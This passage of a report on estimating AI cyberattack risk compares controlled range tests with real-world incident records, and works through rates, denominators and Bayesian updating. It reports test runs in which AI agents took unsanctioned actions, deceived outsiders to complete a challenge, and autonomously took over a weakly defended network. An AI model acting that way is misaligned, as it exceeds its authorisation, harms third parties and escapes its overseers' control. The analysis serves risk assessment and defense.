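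| AISI's July runs, with Anthropic and OpenAI models | 10 runs, 19 actions | Known: 122 runs |

Adding one intrusion, three organisations and ten runs gives 14, but this total mixes different units. Counting each of the 700 agents at Hugging Face instead of the one intrusion would raise it to 713. OpenAI's claim that every major AI company has found the same problem suggests that the true total is higher, but the claim includes no figures for those companies. California alleges 80 or more losses of control at OpenAI, but these can't simply be added to the total because they may include the Hugging Face case.

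To turn Anthropic's three organisations into a rate, an analyst would need to know how many comparable tests the company ran. Three in 1,000 would be 0.3%, while three in a million would be 0.0003%. Tests are comparable if they used similar models and tasks, offered a similar way onto the internet and had a similar chance of revealing an incident. Tests that nobody reviewed shouldn't be counted as free of incidents.

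A rise in incidents is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests. If its models behave as before, a company that runs twice as many tests will find about twice as many incidents. It may also find more because it has improved its monitoring.

### From a test result to a real-world risk

Applying a test result to the world outside takes several adjustments, and some of them raise the estimate.

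AISI switched off filters that ordinary customers can't switch off, so its results probably overstate what those customers could do with the same models. The results are a better guide to attackers who use an open-weight model or have got around the filters. A refusal in one setting also doesn't guarantee a refusal in another. Booz Allen found that OpenAI's general model refused a task that involved avoiding detection, but a version tuned for cybersecurity carried it out.

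AISI's ranges also had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The agents had already been given access to the network when the attack began. The 3 in 10 success rate under these conditions is therefore probably too high an estimate for attacks on a company with a competent security team. Human caution stopped the worst of the July actions, though AISI says it did so only narrowly in several cases.

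Criminals can try thousands of networks and break into the weak ones, whereas an agent on a range has to defeat the network it is given. According to the security firm GreyNoise, cited by NDTV, the PaperCut campaign compromised at least 440 installations belonging to 395 organisations in 48 countries. It broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. An agent that failed against 99% of its targets could still compromise 400 organisations if it tried 40,000.

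Motive is harder to infer from a test. AISI supplied the goal, so the April result can't show how many people will tell an agent to take over a company's network. In the July runs, the agents deceived outsiders in order to solve a challenge. The same behaviour could therefore appear in ordinary work if an agent has a difficult task, an open internet connection and no approved way to finish. How often those conditions occur together is unknown.

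The last adjustment is for the number of deployments. Suppose companies give agents a million tasks a year, that one in 1,000 is as difficult and as loosely controlled as AISI's, and that ordinary safeguards stop 95% of the unsanctioned actions. (All of these figures are invented.) The expected number of tasks in which an agent acts against outsiders is

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 4 a year.

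If only one task in 100,000 resembles AISI's, the estimate is 0.04. The assumption about how many tasks resemble AISI's changes the estimate by a factor of 100, while the interval around the 8% changes it by a factor of about three. A survey of how companies use agents would therefore improve the estimate more than additional test runs would.

The same arithmetic shows that a short test without incidents gives little assurance to a company with many deployments. To be 95% confident that agents misbehave in fewer than one task in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 independent runs without an incident. It would also have to check every run closely enough to notice any misbehavior.

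### The case for tests and the case for field records

People who rely on tests argue that waiting for attacks means learning about a danger only after it has harmed someone. Tests can reveal an ability before criminals have it, and researchers can repeat them under fixed conditions. In April, AISI showed that a model could take over a small, weakly defended network, seven months before Google reported attackers automating even the break-in. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* also predicts that a rough overview of what AI can do will be easier to maintain than one of how attackers use it.

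People who rely on field records reply that damage depends on defenders, money and motives, none of which a test measures well. A stolen database is evidence that an attack worked against a real company. Field records sometimes contain a usable denominator. GreyNoise found that the attackers in the PaperCut campaign had taken operating system or domain secrets from 147 victims. If each victim is one of the 395 organisations the attackers broke into, they took such secrets from 37% of them. The figure excludes any organisations they tried and failed to enter.

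Tests have sometimes understated AI's progress on cyber tasks. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded even that trend. AISI had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable, which lowered the scores. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests could not measure the full extent of its ability.

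Tests with artificial problems have overstated models' ability. When Booz Allen gave models a small program with a planted flaw, models of every kind scored close to the maximum. When it used a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, nine leading models scored zero. Only Anthropic's most advanced models found the flaw, and only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it.

Booz Allen's results also show that testing a model alone can understate what an attacker could do with it. Without help, Claude Sonnet 5 got no further than the initial break-in, but Booz Allen says Claude Sonnet rivalled Claude Mythos when connected to software designed for running attacks. The company wants the United States to invest more in both offensive and defensive AI, so independent testers should check these results before anyone relies on them.

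Field records can lag behind what attackers are doing. Google's September statement may have been out of date when published. A study of criminals' online discussions from January to July 2025 found that the criminals were generally sceptical about AI's usefulness for attacks, but *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* says this finding is probably out of date.

Counts of published exploits can also exaggerate a threat. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (2026) reports that security researchers had to check each one.

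Which of the two sources to use depends on the decision. A software maker that wants to know whether an agent could exploit its product should test an agent on it, because one success is enough to justify a fix. An insurer setting a price needs to know how often attacks cause losses, and it can't learn that from range results, however many it has.

A planner can also use tests to form an initial estimate and field records to update it. Suppose a planner responsible for 400 large hospitals judges from test results that each has about a 1% yearly chance of an AI-run breach, and gives this estimate the weight of 2 events in 200 hospital-years. Over the next year, nobody reports such a breach. If investigators recognise every AI-run breach, the estimate falls to 2 ÷ 600, or 0.33%. If they recognise only one in five, five years without a report are as informative as one year with full detection,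 so the 400 hospital-years count as about 80 and the estimate falls only to 2 ÷ 280, or 0.71%.
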